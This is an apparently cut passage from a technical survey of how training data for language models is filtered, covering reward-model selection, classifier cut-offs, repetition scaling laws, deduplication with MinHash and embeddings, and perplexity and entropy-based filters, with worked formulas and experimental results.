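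A related experiment, which included the Bradley–Terry loss, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and used them to select responses from the original HelpSteer pool. The top 30% averaged 3.22 for the model that learned from ratings and 3.04 for the one that learned from comparisons, a gap of 0.18 points. When the same two models picked the best of four responses to each prompt, the gap was 0.016 points, too small to distinguish from zero. As the offset argument predicts, the comparison-trained model was about as good for best-of-n but clearly worse for pooled selection, though still better than random.

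### Why the raw scores still help

Removing the offsets made pooled selection worse, which suggests that they are not only noise. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write twelve more responses to each HelpSteer prompt, scored these with the reward model, and subtracted their average score from the scores of the original responses. This left the ranking within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six open reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Helpfulness fell at every kept fraction tested, from 10% to 70%.

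Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a model trained on comparisons, had the largest loss, at 0.33 points. Subtracting the averages replaced half of its selected responses. The removed responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements averaged 2.65, which accounts for the whole loss, since 0.5 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. The loss was 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, both commercial judge models. On the instruction-following prompts, the share of selected responses that passed the check fell by 6 to 11 percentage points. The results for news summaries were weaker. Four of the six reward models had clear losses, and ArmoRM had no real change.

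Raw scores help because some prompts have better responses than others. In HelpSteer, about 26% of the variation in human ratings is between prompts, so a filter that keeps the best 30% of responses should take more from the prompts with better responses. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes that information along with any offset unrelated to quality. After the subtraction, the filter took up to 102 fewer responses from the third of prompts with the best-rated responses and up to 91 more from the third with the worst-rated.

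A model trained only on comparisons most likely picks up this information because the same network scores every prompt. If the comparisons teach it to give higher scores to responses that answer the question, four responses that all answer their question will tend to score high. Across HelpSteer prompts, the average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58 for the six models. When the researchers replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the useful part of the offset seems to come from how well responses fit their prompts.

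However, the offsets are not always informative. In HelpSteer2, average human ratings hardly differ between prompts, yet differences between prompts account for 34–64% of the variation in the six models' scores. Released reward models also gave lower average scores to responses to longer prompts, although the human ratings showed no clear difference. A pooled filter would therefore discard a larger share of the responses to long prompts without good reason. Fixed thresholds are especially hard to transfer between datasets. For five of the six models, a threshold that kept 30% of the responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26–35% of those in the other half but 46–60% of those in HelpSteer2.

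These results all concern the ratings of the selected responses, and it is still unclear how much they affect a model trained on those responses. In a preliminary test, the researchers fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on preference data filtered either by raw scores or by scores with the averages subtracted. They found no difference between the two filters, but both fine-tuned models won only 50–51% of comparisons with the original model. The training had almost no visible effect, so the test could hardly have shown which filter was better.

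### Reward models in laboratories' pipelines

Large laboratories were selecting fine-tuning data with reward models by 2024. For Llama 3, Meta's team sampled several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward score, a method called best-of-n selection. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, from the same year, relied heavily on machine-written fine-tuning data that a reward model had helped to filter. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes the same pipeline for general questions in a later family of NVIDIA models. The team combined machine-written prompts with prompts from users and had DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, write several responses to each. A reward model with 70 billion parameters then selected among the responses.

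For mathematics, the team generated 16 solutions to each problem with DeepSeek-R1 and removed any that did not reach the expected answer. Mathematics made up 67% of the 33 million fine-tuning samples and chat only 0.12%, so for most of the data the team didn't need a reward model to identify correct solutions.

More recent NVIDIA pipelines rely mainly on such checks and on judge models. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a proof checker tests formal proofs, and programs test whether responses follow precise instructions. A judge model removes simulated conversations in which a participant acts against its assigned goals. Rules then remove repetitive reasoning and phrases such as "our nation" that suggest political allegiance in the model that generated the data.

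Best-of-n is still used, but a judge model can replace the reward model. To make financial training data for *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), one model wrote five answers to each question, and a larger judge model picked the best based on accuracy, method and logic. A smaller model then removed question-answer pairs without a complete answer, which makes sense because the best of five answers can still be useless. After further cleaning, 366,243 pairs remained.

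*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports some stricter rules. For part of the image and video data, the team kept free-form answers only if a judge reported at least 0.90 confidence that they matched a reference answer. The team also removed reasoning responses shorter than 5,000 tokens, even correct ones, to concentrate on long, multi-step work. These pipelines all come from one company, and other laboratories may still use reward models more widely.

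Fixed thresholds are still a problem when a judge model replaces the reward model. *Bagpiper* (2026), a paper on an audio model, kept fine-tuning samples with an average rating above 3 on five criteria. When Qwen3-235B was the judge, the median rating was 3.19 and the filter kept 75% of the samples. With GPT-OSS-120B, the median was 4.88 and the same filter kept all of them.

Thresholds can also discard useful comparisons. For preference data, *CuratorKIT* requires the better response to score above the threshold and the worse one below it. At the 0.7 threshold in the toolkit's example, this rule discards a pair scoring 0.95 and 0.72 but keeps a pair scoring 0.71 and 0.69, even though the gap between the first pair's scores is more than ten times as large.

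### Benchmark accuracy and selection

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. The best known benchmark, RewardBench, gives a model two responses to the same prompt and checks whether the better one gets the higher score. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 leading open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that improvements on RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably come with higher scores on newer benchmarks. They also cite several studies in which RewardBench scores were weakly or inversely related to results in best-of-n selection or in training.

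In the same work, RewardBench and RMB, a benchmark that includes best-of-n tests, ranked two models in opposite order. INF-ORM, which has 70 billion parameters, scored 95.1 on RewardBench and 70.5 on RMB. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 90.3 and 78.1, respectively. Liu's team built the smaller model, so the comparison warrants some caution. The top of the RewardBench list is less varied than it looks, since 16 of the 20 leading models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

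Accuracy within a prompt misses most of what determines the quality of a pooled selection. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how much each of the six reward models would gain on HelpSteer if it kept its ranking within each prompt but took the ideal number of responses from each prompt. This would close about 90% of the gap to a perfect selection. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because "perfect" here means matching the ratings of one person per response, including that person's mistakes. But it suggests that better ranking within prompts could add little to a pooled selection.

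Among nine scorers, the one with the highest RewardBench accuracy selected responses rated 0.04 to 0.09 points below the best selection. Choosing a scorer by a trial run of pooled selection, rather than by accuracy within prompts, gained 0.04 points on new prompts. That gain disappeared when the researchers left out the 57 prompts whose four responses all had the same rating, so the evidence for this method is weak. Still, a trial needs only a few hundred labelled responses, and unlike a benchmark, it can use the developer's own prompts and the fraction of responses they plan to keep.

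### Weighting the comparisons behind a reward model

The comparisons that train a reward model also vary in quality, and developers can filter or weight them too. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, developed a method called dataweighting, which gives every comparison a weight w_i and trains the reward model on the weighted sum of the losses. The weights come from a small, trusted target set:

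1. Start with every weight at 1 and train the reward model for a number of steps.
2. For each comparison, calculate how a slightly larger weight would have changed the trained model's loss on the target set. This quantity is called a metagradient, because the calculation runs back through the training steps.
3. Raise the weights of comparisons that would have lowered that loss, reduce the others, and continue training.

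The team trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 155,000 human comparisons from Arena, a website where people vote between chatbot responses. The target set had 6,796 comparisons in mathematics, science and coding. On new comparisons of the same kind, the loss was 0.663 when all training comparisons had equal weight and 0.557 when the weights were learned. A model that scored both responses in every pair equally would have a loss of log 2, or 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than guessing in these subjects. In a separate test, learned weights gave a loss of 0.578, while the best method that kept some comparisons and discarded the rest gave 0.619.

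Weighting also made machine-written labels more useful. The team combined 45,000 comparisons labelled by humans with 110,000 labelled by Gemini 3 Flash. With equal weights, the mixture gave worse results than the human comparisons alone, but with learned weights it gave the best results. The method doesn't need to treat human and machine labels differently, since it sets each comparison's weight by how that comparison affects the target loss.

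Calculating the weights takes a lot of computation, but developers can reuse them. Weights learned with the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team trained a simple rule that predicts a weight from the text of a comparison. A rule learned from a set with 45,000 Arena comparisons worked on all 155,000, including those outside that set.

Weights can also be chosen for a target other than a Bradley–Terry loss. In one experiment, the team still trained the reward model on the Bradley–Terry loss, but chose weights so that the average reward score of each chatbot's responses would rank the chatbots in the same order as human votes. Over nine tests with chatbots held back from training, the median rank correlation with the human order was 0.83 with equal weights, 0.88 with weights chosen for the Bradley–Terry loss and 0.95 with weights chosen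 for the ranking. These averages combine scores from different prompts, so they can depend on the offsets that the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine. Choosing weights to improve the quality of the selected responses might therefore improve pooled selection, although calculating the metagradients would require a smooth approximation of the cut-off.

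## What a quality cut-off does to the data and the trained model

A quality cut-off shrinks the corpus and changes the mix of text in it. The kept fraction k determines how much the mix changes, and the scoring method determines which kinds of text make up a larger share.

### How far a cut-off moves the data

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q. It is the average, over texts drawn from P, of the log of how much more probable P makes each text than Q does:

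KL(P‖Q) = average over x drawn from P of log(P(x) / Q(x))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a filter keeps the top k of a pool, each surviving text makes up 1/k times as large a share of the data as before. The log ratio is therefore log(1/k) for every surviving text, and so is the average:

KL(kept‖pool) = log(1/k)

This comes to 0.69 nats when the filter keeps half the pool, 2.30 nats at 10% and 4.61 nats at 1%. The values for successive filters add up, so keeping 10% of the pool and then 10% of that also gives 4.61 nats. The formula assumes that the text alone determines whether it is kept, because dropping texts at random would shrink the pool without changing its mix.

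The divergence doesn't show which texts gain. For that, one needs the pass rate of each kind of text, meaning the share of it that survives:

new share = old share × pass rate / k

Suppose 90% of a pool consists of ordinary pages, such as listings and comment threads, and 5% of these pass the filter. The other 10% consists of explanatory articles, and 40% of these pass. The filter keeps 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.085, or 8.5% of the pool. Explanatory articles make up 0.040 / 0.085 = 47% of the kept data, up from 10% of the pool, even though the filter removed 60% of them.

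The total divergence in this example is log(1/0.085), or 2.47 nats. The new balance between the two kinds accounts for only 0.45 of that. The other 2.02 nats come from selection within each kind, mostly from keeping only 5% of the ordinary pages. A developer who checks only the balance of subjects would miss most of the change.

A cut-off that keeps a fraction k of the data can increase a kind of text's share by at most a factor of 1/k, but it can reduce that share by any factor. If k is 8.5%, a kind of text that passes 0.1% of the time falls to about 1/85 of its former share.

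### What a classifier's ranking favours

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper from Apple and Oxford presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) show that many developers are only partly right to assume that a classifier trained on a reference set selects web pages that resemble that set.

Their argument starts with an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference texts and web texts. Let p_ref(x) be the probability of a text x in the reference set and p_web(x) its probability on the web. The classifier's score is the chance that x came from the reference set:

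s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)) = r(x) / (1 + r(x)), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_web(x)

The score rises with r, so the classifier ranks texts by how much more common they are in the reference set than on the web. If text A has a probability of 4 in a million in the reference set and 2 in a million on the web, its ratio is 2 and its score is 0.67. If text B has a probability of 1 in a million in the reference set and 0.1 in a million on the web, its ratio is 10 and its score is 0.91. B scores higher, although A is four times as common in the reference set. A text's score therefore depends on how rare it is on the web as well as how common it is in the reference set.

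The same ranking applies to the reference texts themselves. If the filter keeps web texts with a ratio of at least τ, the distribution of the kept data is

p_kept(x) = p_web(x) / k = p_ref(x) / (k × r(x)) where r(x) ≥ τ, and 0 elsewhere

Unlike the reference set, the kept data therefore has no texts with a ratio below τ. With τ = 5, the filter would remove everything like text A, even though the developer put such texts in the reference set as good examples. Nait Saada's team calls this an implicit filtering of the reference set.

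### The Apple and Oxford experiments

To test the account, the team trained models with 350 million parameters on web text chosen with different reference sets and different values of k. The text came from RedPajama-V2, a public collection of 32 trillion tokens, so even strict filters left enough to train on without repeats. The team then measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and loss on the reference set, which shows how well the model predicts those texts.

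Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, except with a reference set of mathematical web pages, where it dropped again at the smallest k, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. Loss on the reference set fell and then rose for every set except the ARC-Easy questions. It should have fallen steadily if the filter worked by imitating the reference set. For two of the sets, OpenOrca (instructions and answers) and KnowledgePile (specialist web pages), the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filtering.

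If a model fits its training data perfectly, its loss on the reference set is a constant plus KL(ref‖kept), so a rising loss means that the kept data has moved away from the reference set. In theory, this divergence becomes infinite if the filter excludes all of some kind of reference text. A real model still gives such text a small probability, so its loss rises but stays finite. Models with 350 million parameters are far from a perfect fit, so their loss measures the divergence only indirectly, but the next experiment supports the same conclusion.

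The team divided KnowledgePile into ten equal groups by the classifier's scores. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring group and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring one. Averaging the loss over all ten groups produces the U shape. The highest-scoring groups also had embeddings closest to those of the ARC-Easy questions. Fine-tuning a larger model on the top group alone improved its ARC-Easy results, while fine-tuning on all of KnowledgePile did not. The text that the classifier scores low is therefore also the text that helps least on ARC-Easy.

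A comparison with importance sampling supports this explanation. Importance sampling selects web texts so that their overall mix matches the reference set, without favoring texts that are rare on the web. With OpenOrca as the reference set, the model trained on importance-sampled texts predicted the reference texts better than the model trained on the classifier's selection, but its benchmark accuracy was lower. It was more accurate only when the reference set was the benchmark itself.

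The paper claims that filtered web text can be better for training than the reference set, even when the reference set is large enough to train on. The team first used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web pool. They then used this selection as a new, practically unlimited reference set to train a second classifier, which kept the top 1% of the pool. A model trained on the 20% selection reached an accuracy of 50.1%, and one trained on the 1% selection reached 53.8%. Because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, the experiment compares a loose filter with a stricter one trained on its output. It doesn't show that filtered web pages are better for training than a large body of carefully edited writing.

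### Whether the scores measure quality

Nait Saada's team also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a general sense. One dataset is better "data-conditioned" than another if, after the same amount of training, a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. With perfect training, this would be nearly impossible, because training on the same kind of text as the test should work best. Real training is imperfect, and clean text can be so much easier to learn from that it also makes the model better at predicting messy text.

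The team checked the test on artificial data by shuffling the tokens in a varying share of documents. As expected, training on text with fewer shuffled documents generally improved predictions on text with more of them, although models trained on entirely unshuffled text were an exception. When the team divided web text into separate bands by quality score, the middle bands did better than both the bottom 30% and the top 5%, so higher scores did not consistently mean better results.

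Failing this demanding test doesn't prove that a score is useless, since even an excellent collection of legal judgments might fail it because it teaches a model little about recipes. But failure does suggest that a high score partly reflects a particular style or subject. For instance, with OpenOrca as the reference set, the classifier rated short documents as better because OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages.

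*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* concludes that these filters work mainly by removing bad text, and it advises against trying to select a tiny "golden" subset. The loss curves and the weak results for the top 5% support this. The benchmark results fit less well, since accuracy mostly kept rising as k fell, and the top 1% beat the top 20%. A developer who cares only about tests like ARC-Easy would still have a reason to filter strictly. The summary accompanying the conference version concludes only that current filters may not measure quality as directly as people assume.

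### Strictness and the size of the training run

The best k may depend on how much computation a developer has. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, studied this with a filter called BETR, which openly selects text that resembles benchmark questions. It has three steps:

1. Compute embeddings for the training questions of the chosen benchmarks and for 10 million web documents.
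2. Let each question rank the documents by similarity, and score each document by the best rank that any question gives it.
3. Train a fastText classifier to recognise the top 10% of these documents, and use it to score the whole pool.

The team trained more than 500 models and fitted curves that predict accuracy from the amount of computation. When BETR selected data for the ten benchmarks used in the evaluation, models trained on that data needed about a fifth of the computation to reach the same accuracy as models trained on unfiltered data. They needed 35–55% of the computation that models trained with existing filters did.

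The team then compared four values of k on Nemotron-CC, a large public web dataset. For training runs below 10²¹ arithmetic operations, keeping the top 3% of tokens was best. Around 10²² operations the best choice was 10%, and beyond 10²³ it was 30%. For scale, 10²⁰ operations would train a model with a billion parameters on about 17 billion tokens, and 10²³ would train one with 30 billion parameters on about 560 billion. The team summarised the trend as

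best k, in percent = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where C is the number of operations. Each 16-fold increase in computation doubles the share worth keeping. Taken literally, the formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but the team had no results near that point and warns that the curve may bend before it gets there. Even "100%" would not mean the raw web, because Nemotron-CC had already been through cleaning and contains 1.9 trillion machine-written tokens. The trend is also much more gradual when developers train a small model for longer instead of making the model larger.

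Nait Saada and colleagues looked for the same pattern with their own filters and found no clear trend after allowing for noise. They suspect the BETR result depends on extrapolation. But their largest runs used about 10²¹ operations, and over the range they tested, the BETR formula predicts that the best k rises only from about 2% to 7%. Noisy benchmark scores could easily hide a shift that small, so the disagreement is weaker than it appears.

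### Strict filters and repeated data

The BETR experiments assumed an unlimited supply of text. In practice, a strict filter can leave too little for a long training run. The top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted to train on 15 trillion would have to go through it about 24 times. The developer then has to choose between repeating good text and adding worse text that the model has not yet seen.

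In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues tested this choice by comparing ten passes over the DCLM selection, the top 10% of a larger dataset, with one pass over the larger dataset, using the same total number of training tokens. The ten passes gave better benchmark results, but only after the team increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise its data. The table shows how much repetition lowered the average score over the 22 DCLM tasks for models with 12.6 billion parameters, each trained on a total of 252 billion tokens of DCLM data.

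| Passes over the data | Usual weight decay | Doubled weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Performance barely dropped with two passes, but it dropped 2.7 points with ten, even with the better setting. The results also depend on how much distinct text there is for each parameter. When the strict selection was too small for the model, training on it repeatedly could give worse results than a single pass over the larger dataset. If data were much scarcer than computation, the team expects a few passes over the looser dataset would work best.

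Repetition has a limit because a model learns less from each new pass over the same data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) sets out one formula for this limit, in which U distinct tokens are worth at most U × (1 + R*) fresh ones, however often a model sees them. R* is a constant fitted to experiments. If R* were 15, 100 billion distinct tokens would be worth at most 1.6 trillion fresh ones.

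Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, combine quality and repetition in one formula. The team, at ByteDance, divided web text into six bands by quality score. A band with M distinct tokens, repeated R times in a training run of K tokens, contributes

information = f × M × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

Here f is the value of a token in that band, and λ is the speed at which the model absorbs a text. In the fitted formula, f falls by about 60% from each band to the next. λ increases with model size, so a larger model gains more from the first few passes and less from later ones. This is a reason to expect larger models to need a wider range of text.

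The formula predicted the results of new mixtures and of models with up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%. In one pair of runs, repeating the top 5% of text about 16 times gave a worse final result than repeating it about 10 times, although the two models had looked similar early in training. For a pool of 500 billion tokens, these are the mixtures that the formula recommends:

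| Model and training tokens | From the top 5% | From the next 15% | From the next 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters; 300 billion | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 7 billion parameters; 300 billion | 55% | 44% | under 1% |
| 7 billion parameters; 1 trillion | 40% | 39% | 21% |

The share from the top 5% falls as the model or the training run grows, which agrees with the BETR trend. But every mixture in the table includes almost nothing from the bottom 60% of the pool. In the longest run, the model would train on the top 5% about 16 times, so a number of repeats that is harmful in one run may be best in a longer one.

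### Training without a filter

If larger training runs work better with looser filters, a large enough run might need no filter. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested this in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, using random samples of Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most of these datasets. They applied five filters to their smallest sample, which had 670 million tokens. The filters ranged from a simple language filter to the full DCLM procedure. They then trained models of different sizes on each version for as long as the results kept improving, and judged each model by its loss on three collections of English text.

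Training on the unfiltered sample gave the worst results when little computation was used, but with enough computation, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on it than on the output of any of the five filters. This is surprising because only 28% of the sample passed the English filter and all the evaluation texts were in English. A shortage of data partly explains the result. The full DCLM procedure left 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the model trained on the same text many times. Developers with very large computing budgets and a limited supply of web text would face a similar but less extreme shortage.

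Adding junk to the training data did surprisingly little harm. The researchers mixed in extra web documents with their words in random order. Small models got worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without them, presumably because a shuffled document still shows which words occur together. The researchers suggest that a large model can keep what it learns from bad text separate from what it learns from good text, while a small one lacks the capacity. They prove a version of this for a simple linear model that learns several tasks with clearly different inputs. The tasks don't interfere if the model has enough capacity for all of them, but its error must increase if it has less.

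The researchers do, however, expect a model to learn false statements that it reads often, such as that Copenhagen is the capital of France. They had a judge model compare web pages with questions from four MMLU subjects, and found at least ten times as many pages supporting the correct answers as contradicting them. The check was brief, but it suggests that most of what filters remove is useless or irrelevant rather than wrong.

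The computation needed for unfiltered data to overtake filtered data grows quickly with the size of the sample. In tests with a billion-parameter model, the unfiltered sample overtook one filtered by rules after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, three passes at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. For the full 240-trillion-token pool, Mohri and colleagues project that this would take near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest existing pretraining runs, but this is a very long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. The pool also dates from before 2023 and contains little machine-written text, and they say it is unclear whether a growing share of such text would change the result. For current developers, the experiments support looser filters in very large runs but are hardly a reason to abandon filtering.

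### When keeping only the top-rated examples fails

A cut-off can also hurt at a much smaller scale. For *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) assembled 24 million examples for training models that answer questions about images. Judge models rated every question and answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: formatting, relevance, how far the question depends on the image, and how well the image supports the question. The team then trained models with 460 million parameters on subsets that scored above various thresholds. Thresholds on single qualities generally didn't help, and the full dataset gave better results than subsets that required high ratings on all four.

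The ratings suggest two reasons. First, 97% of the examples scored 4 or 5 on formatting, and more than 85% did on relevance. The team had already cleaned the data, so there was little bad material left to remove. Second, the two ratings that involved the image tended to move in opposite directions. Questions about charts and tables scored well for the match between image and question but lower for dependence on the image, while requests to describe a picture showed the opposite pattern. Requiring high scores on both therefore removes whole types of task rather than the worst examples of each type. Wiedmann and colleagues limit their conclusion to their simple ratings and cite other work in which more elaborate selection did help. Their result also concerns images and fairly small models, so it is only suggestive for text.

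### Benchmark gains and broader gains

Most of the gains in these studies are gains on benchmarks, and often on a few benchmarks of one type. Mizrahi and colleagues published separate results for ten tests, using models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. These are the averages and some of the individual scores:

| Test | No learned filter | DCLM classifier | BETR, aimed at these ten tests |
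|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.6 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.8 | 81.4 | 82.9 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 47.7 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.5 | 60.4 | 63.1 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 43.8 | 43.4 | 47.9 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 25.6 | 24.4 | 26.0 |
| Average of all ten | 63.3 | 64.8 | 66.5 |

The DCLM classifier improves the average by 1.5 points, and nearly all of that comes from the first three of the ten tests in the table. So the filter makes the model clearly better at exam questions, but the average makes the improvement look more general than it is.

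BETR improves scores on all ten tests because it selects data for all ten. In shorter training runs that targeted a single test, the models became specialists. The model targeting HellaSwag scored 61.5 on HellaSwag and 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. The model targeting MMLU scored 50.8 on HellaSwag and 53.0 on MMLU. Selecting for all ten tests similarly produced a model that was weaker on other tests. It averaged 44.2 on 39 other benchmarks, while the model trained on the DCLM selection averaged 46.3. When BETR targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the model scored 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above DCLM's 64.8. This is better evidence of a broad gain because the filter had not selected for those ten.

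The case for strict filters is weaker when models are judged by how well they predict varied text, which is a broader measure than any set of questions. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, filtering improved the prediction of ordinary English text when computation was scarce, so its benefit was not limited to benchmarks. This improvement disappeared as computation grew. In the Apple and Oxford experiments, strict filters improved test scores but made the models worse at predicting much of the reference set. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that filtering may remove knowledge or abilities without anyone noticing, because no benchmark covers them.

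## Measuring novelty and diversity

A quality score rates each text separately, so a filter that keeps the article about cold radiators would also keep a thousand lightly edited copies of it. To avoid this, developers also measure novelty and diversity.

Novelty relative to the corpus is a text's distance from the most similar text in the corpus. Novelty relative to a model is how badly the model predicts the text. Diversity is how much the texts in a set differ from one another. These measures can give conflicting results. A thousand copies of this morning's news report are all new to a model trained last year, but only one is worth adding to the corpus. A list of the multiples of 7 up to 70,000 might be the only one on the web, but a model could predict nearly all of it.

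Ignoring diversity hurts performance in long training runs. Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*, found that the top-scoring pages of FineWeb are more alike in meaning than pages in the dataset as a whole. Models trained on these pages improved quickly at first and then gained less and less. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) also attributes the weak results of top-scoring subsets to a lack of diversity.

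### Exact and near-duplicate removal

The check that takes the least compute finds identical documents. A program computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each document and keeps one document per hash. For *Olmo 3*, this removed about two thirds of the documents that had passed the rule-based filters and left 12.7 billion.

A different date or menu changes a page's hash, so near-copies need another method. The standard one is MinHash, which estimates how many short passages two documents share. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses these steps:

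1. Break each document into overlapping runs of five characters. The overlap J between two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to the runs in each document, and record the smallest value from each function. For any one function, two documents have the same smallest value with probability J.
3. Split the 112 values into 14 bands of 8. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 8 values match in at least one band.
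4. Group candidate pairs with an estimated overlap of at least 0.8 into clusters, and keep one document from each cluster.

The chance that two documents with overlap J become a candidate pair is 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴. This is 92% for an overlap of 0.8 and 5% for an overlap of 0.5, so the program avoids comparing most pairs but misses a few real duplicates. With 8 bands instead of 14, the chance at 0.8 falls to 77%, the figure given in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on a corpus of old Polish texts. MinHash also misses partial copies. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that after near-duplicates were removed, about 6% of sampled documents were at least half contained in the training data.

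Reflection's pipeline adds a more exact check, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A program counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document of a candidate pair into the other. If the two are close enough, it drops the lower-ranked one, with rank based partly on quality. The team accepts some wrong removals in return for speed.

Removing more duplicate text can make a training set worse. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), MinHash reduced a version of FineWeb-Edu from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. The team then compared three ways of removing repeated passages from the remaining documents. The strictest left 800 billion tokens and gave worse benchmark results than the other two, which left 905 and 937 billion. The number of copies can also be useful. The *FineWeb2*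 (2025) team keeps one document from each cluster of duplicates but uses the cluster's size to decide how often to repeat that document in training. This helped even in languages where removing duplicates had made little difference.

### Duplicate removal by embedding

Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so embeddings can match an article with its translation or a thorough rewording, which MinHash cannot do. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) uses SemDeDup, a common method that computes an embedding for each document, clusters the embeddings, and removes documents that are too close to another in the same cluster.

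The similarity threshold for removing near-duplicates is hard to choose. *CuraWeb* (2026) warns that a similarity of 0.95 can mean very different things in different embedding models. In *Spokes*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) set the threshold so that SemDeDup removed half of each of two datasets, then trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. Over ten tests, the average on DCLM data was 52.5, the same as with random selection. On FineWeb it was 44.0, against 45.1 with random selection. Fan's team also got worse results with SemDeDup than with unfiltered FineWeb. But removing half of a dataset probably removes much more than real duplicates, so Lee's results don't rule out a benefit from a milder threshold.

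What counts as a duplicate may also depend on the model. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared how a text and its translation would each change a model's parameters. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated texts, but in stronger models they pointed in similar directions. A stronger model therefore gains less from a second text with the same meaning. In the team's simplified formula, n texts spread evenly over K meanings are worth about

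n / (1 + ρ × (n − 1) / K)

independent texts, where ρ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, of the changes from two texts with the same meaning. Ten million texts that express a million meanings would be worth about 5 million independent texts if ρ is 0.1, but only 1.7 million if ρ is 0.5.

Kazdan's team also embedded 192 million documents from a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Close neighbours became much more common in large samples than the trend in small samples predicted. In a machine-written dataset of 44 million documents, this happened at about a tenth of the sample size. This suggests that machine-written text runs out of new meanings sooner, though the evidence comes from only one such dataset. The team's training experiments used exact copies in place of texts with the same meaning, so they don't show how much harm rewordings do.

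### Surprise under a model

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(token | earlier tokens))

If a language model gives every token in a document a probability of 1/20, the document's perplexity is 20. Computing perplexity requires running a model over every document, and a high value doesn't show why the model predicted the text poorly.

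Peng and colleagues trained models on either the least or the most surprising documents, as measured by perplexity, and tested how well the models predicted other text. Test perplexity, where lower is better, was 16.04 for the least surprising documents and 11.34 for the most surprising. Random selection did best, at 10.75, and selecting by a judge-based rating of how novel a document's knowledge is gave 11.01. The test partly favours random selection, which keeps the original mix of text, but text that a model already predicts well was clearly the worst choice.

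Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, point out that a model's perplexity is unreliable for noisy text and for text unlike its training data. They instead measure how often each of a document's tokens appears in the whole corpus, then calculate the average and spread of those frequencies. Their method was more than 1,000 times faster than computing perplexity and had the best average score across 20 benchmarks in their tests.

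### The entropy-rate filter

Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, tests a filter that measures variety within a document and needs no model. For each word i, let L_i be the length of the shortest run of words that starts there and has not appeared earlier in the document. The estimated entropy rate, in bits per word, is

H = n × log₂ n / (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_n)

In "the cat sat the cat ran", the lengths are 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. They add up to 9, so H = 6 × 2.58 / 9 = 1.72. Six different words would give 2.58. Repeated phrases lower the score because they produce long matches. The estimate is too high for short texts, so Mitchell uses the first 1,500 words of each document and discards shorter ones.

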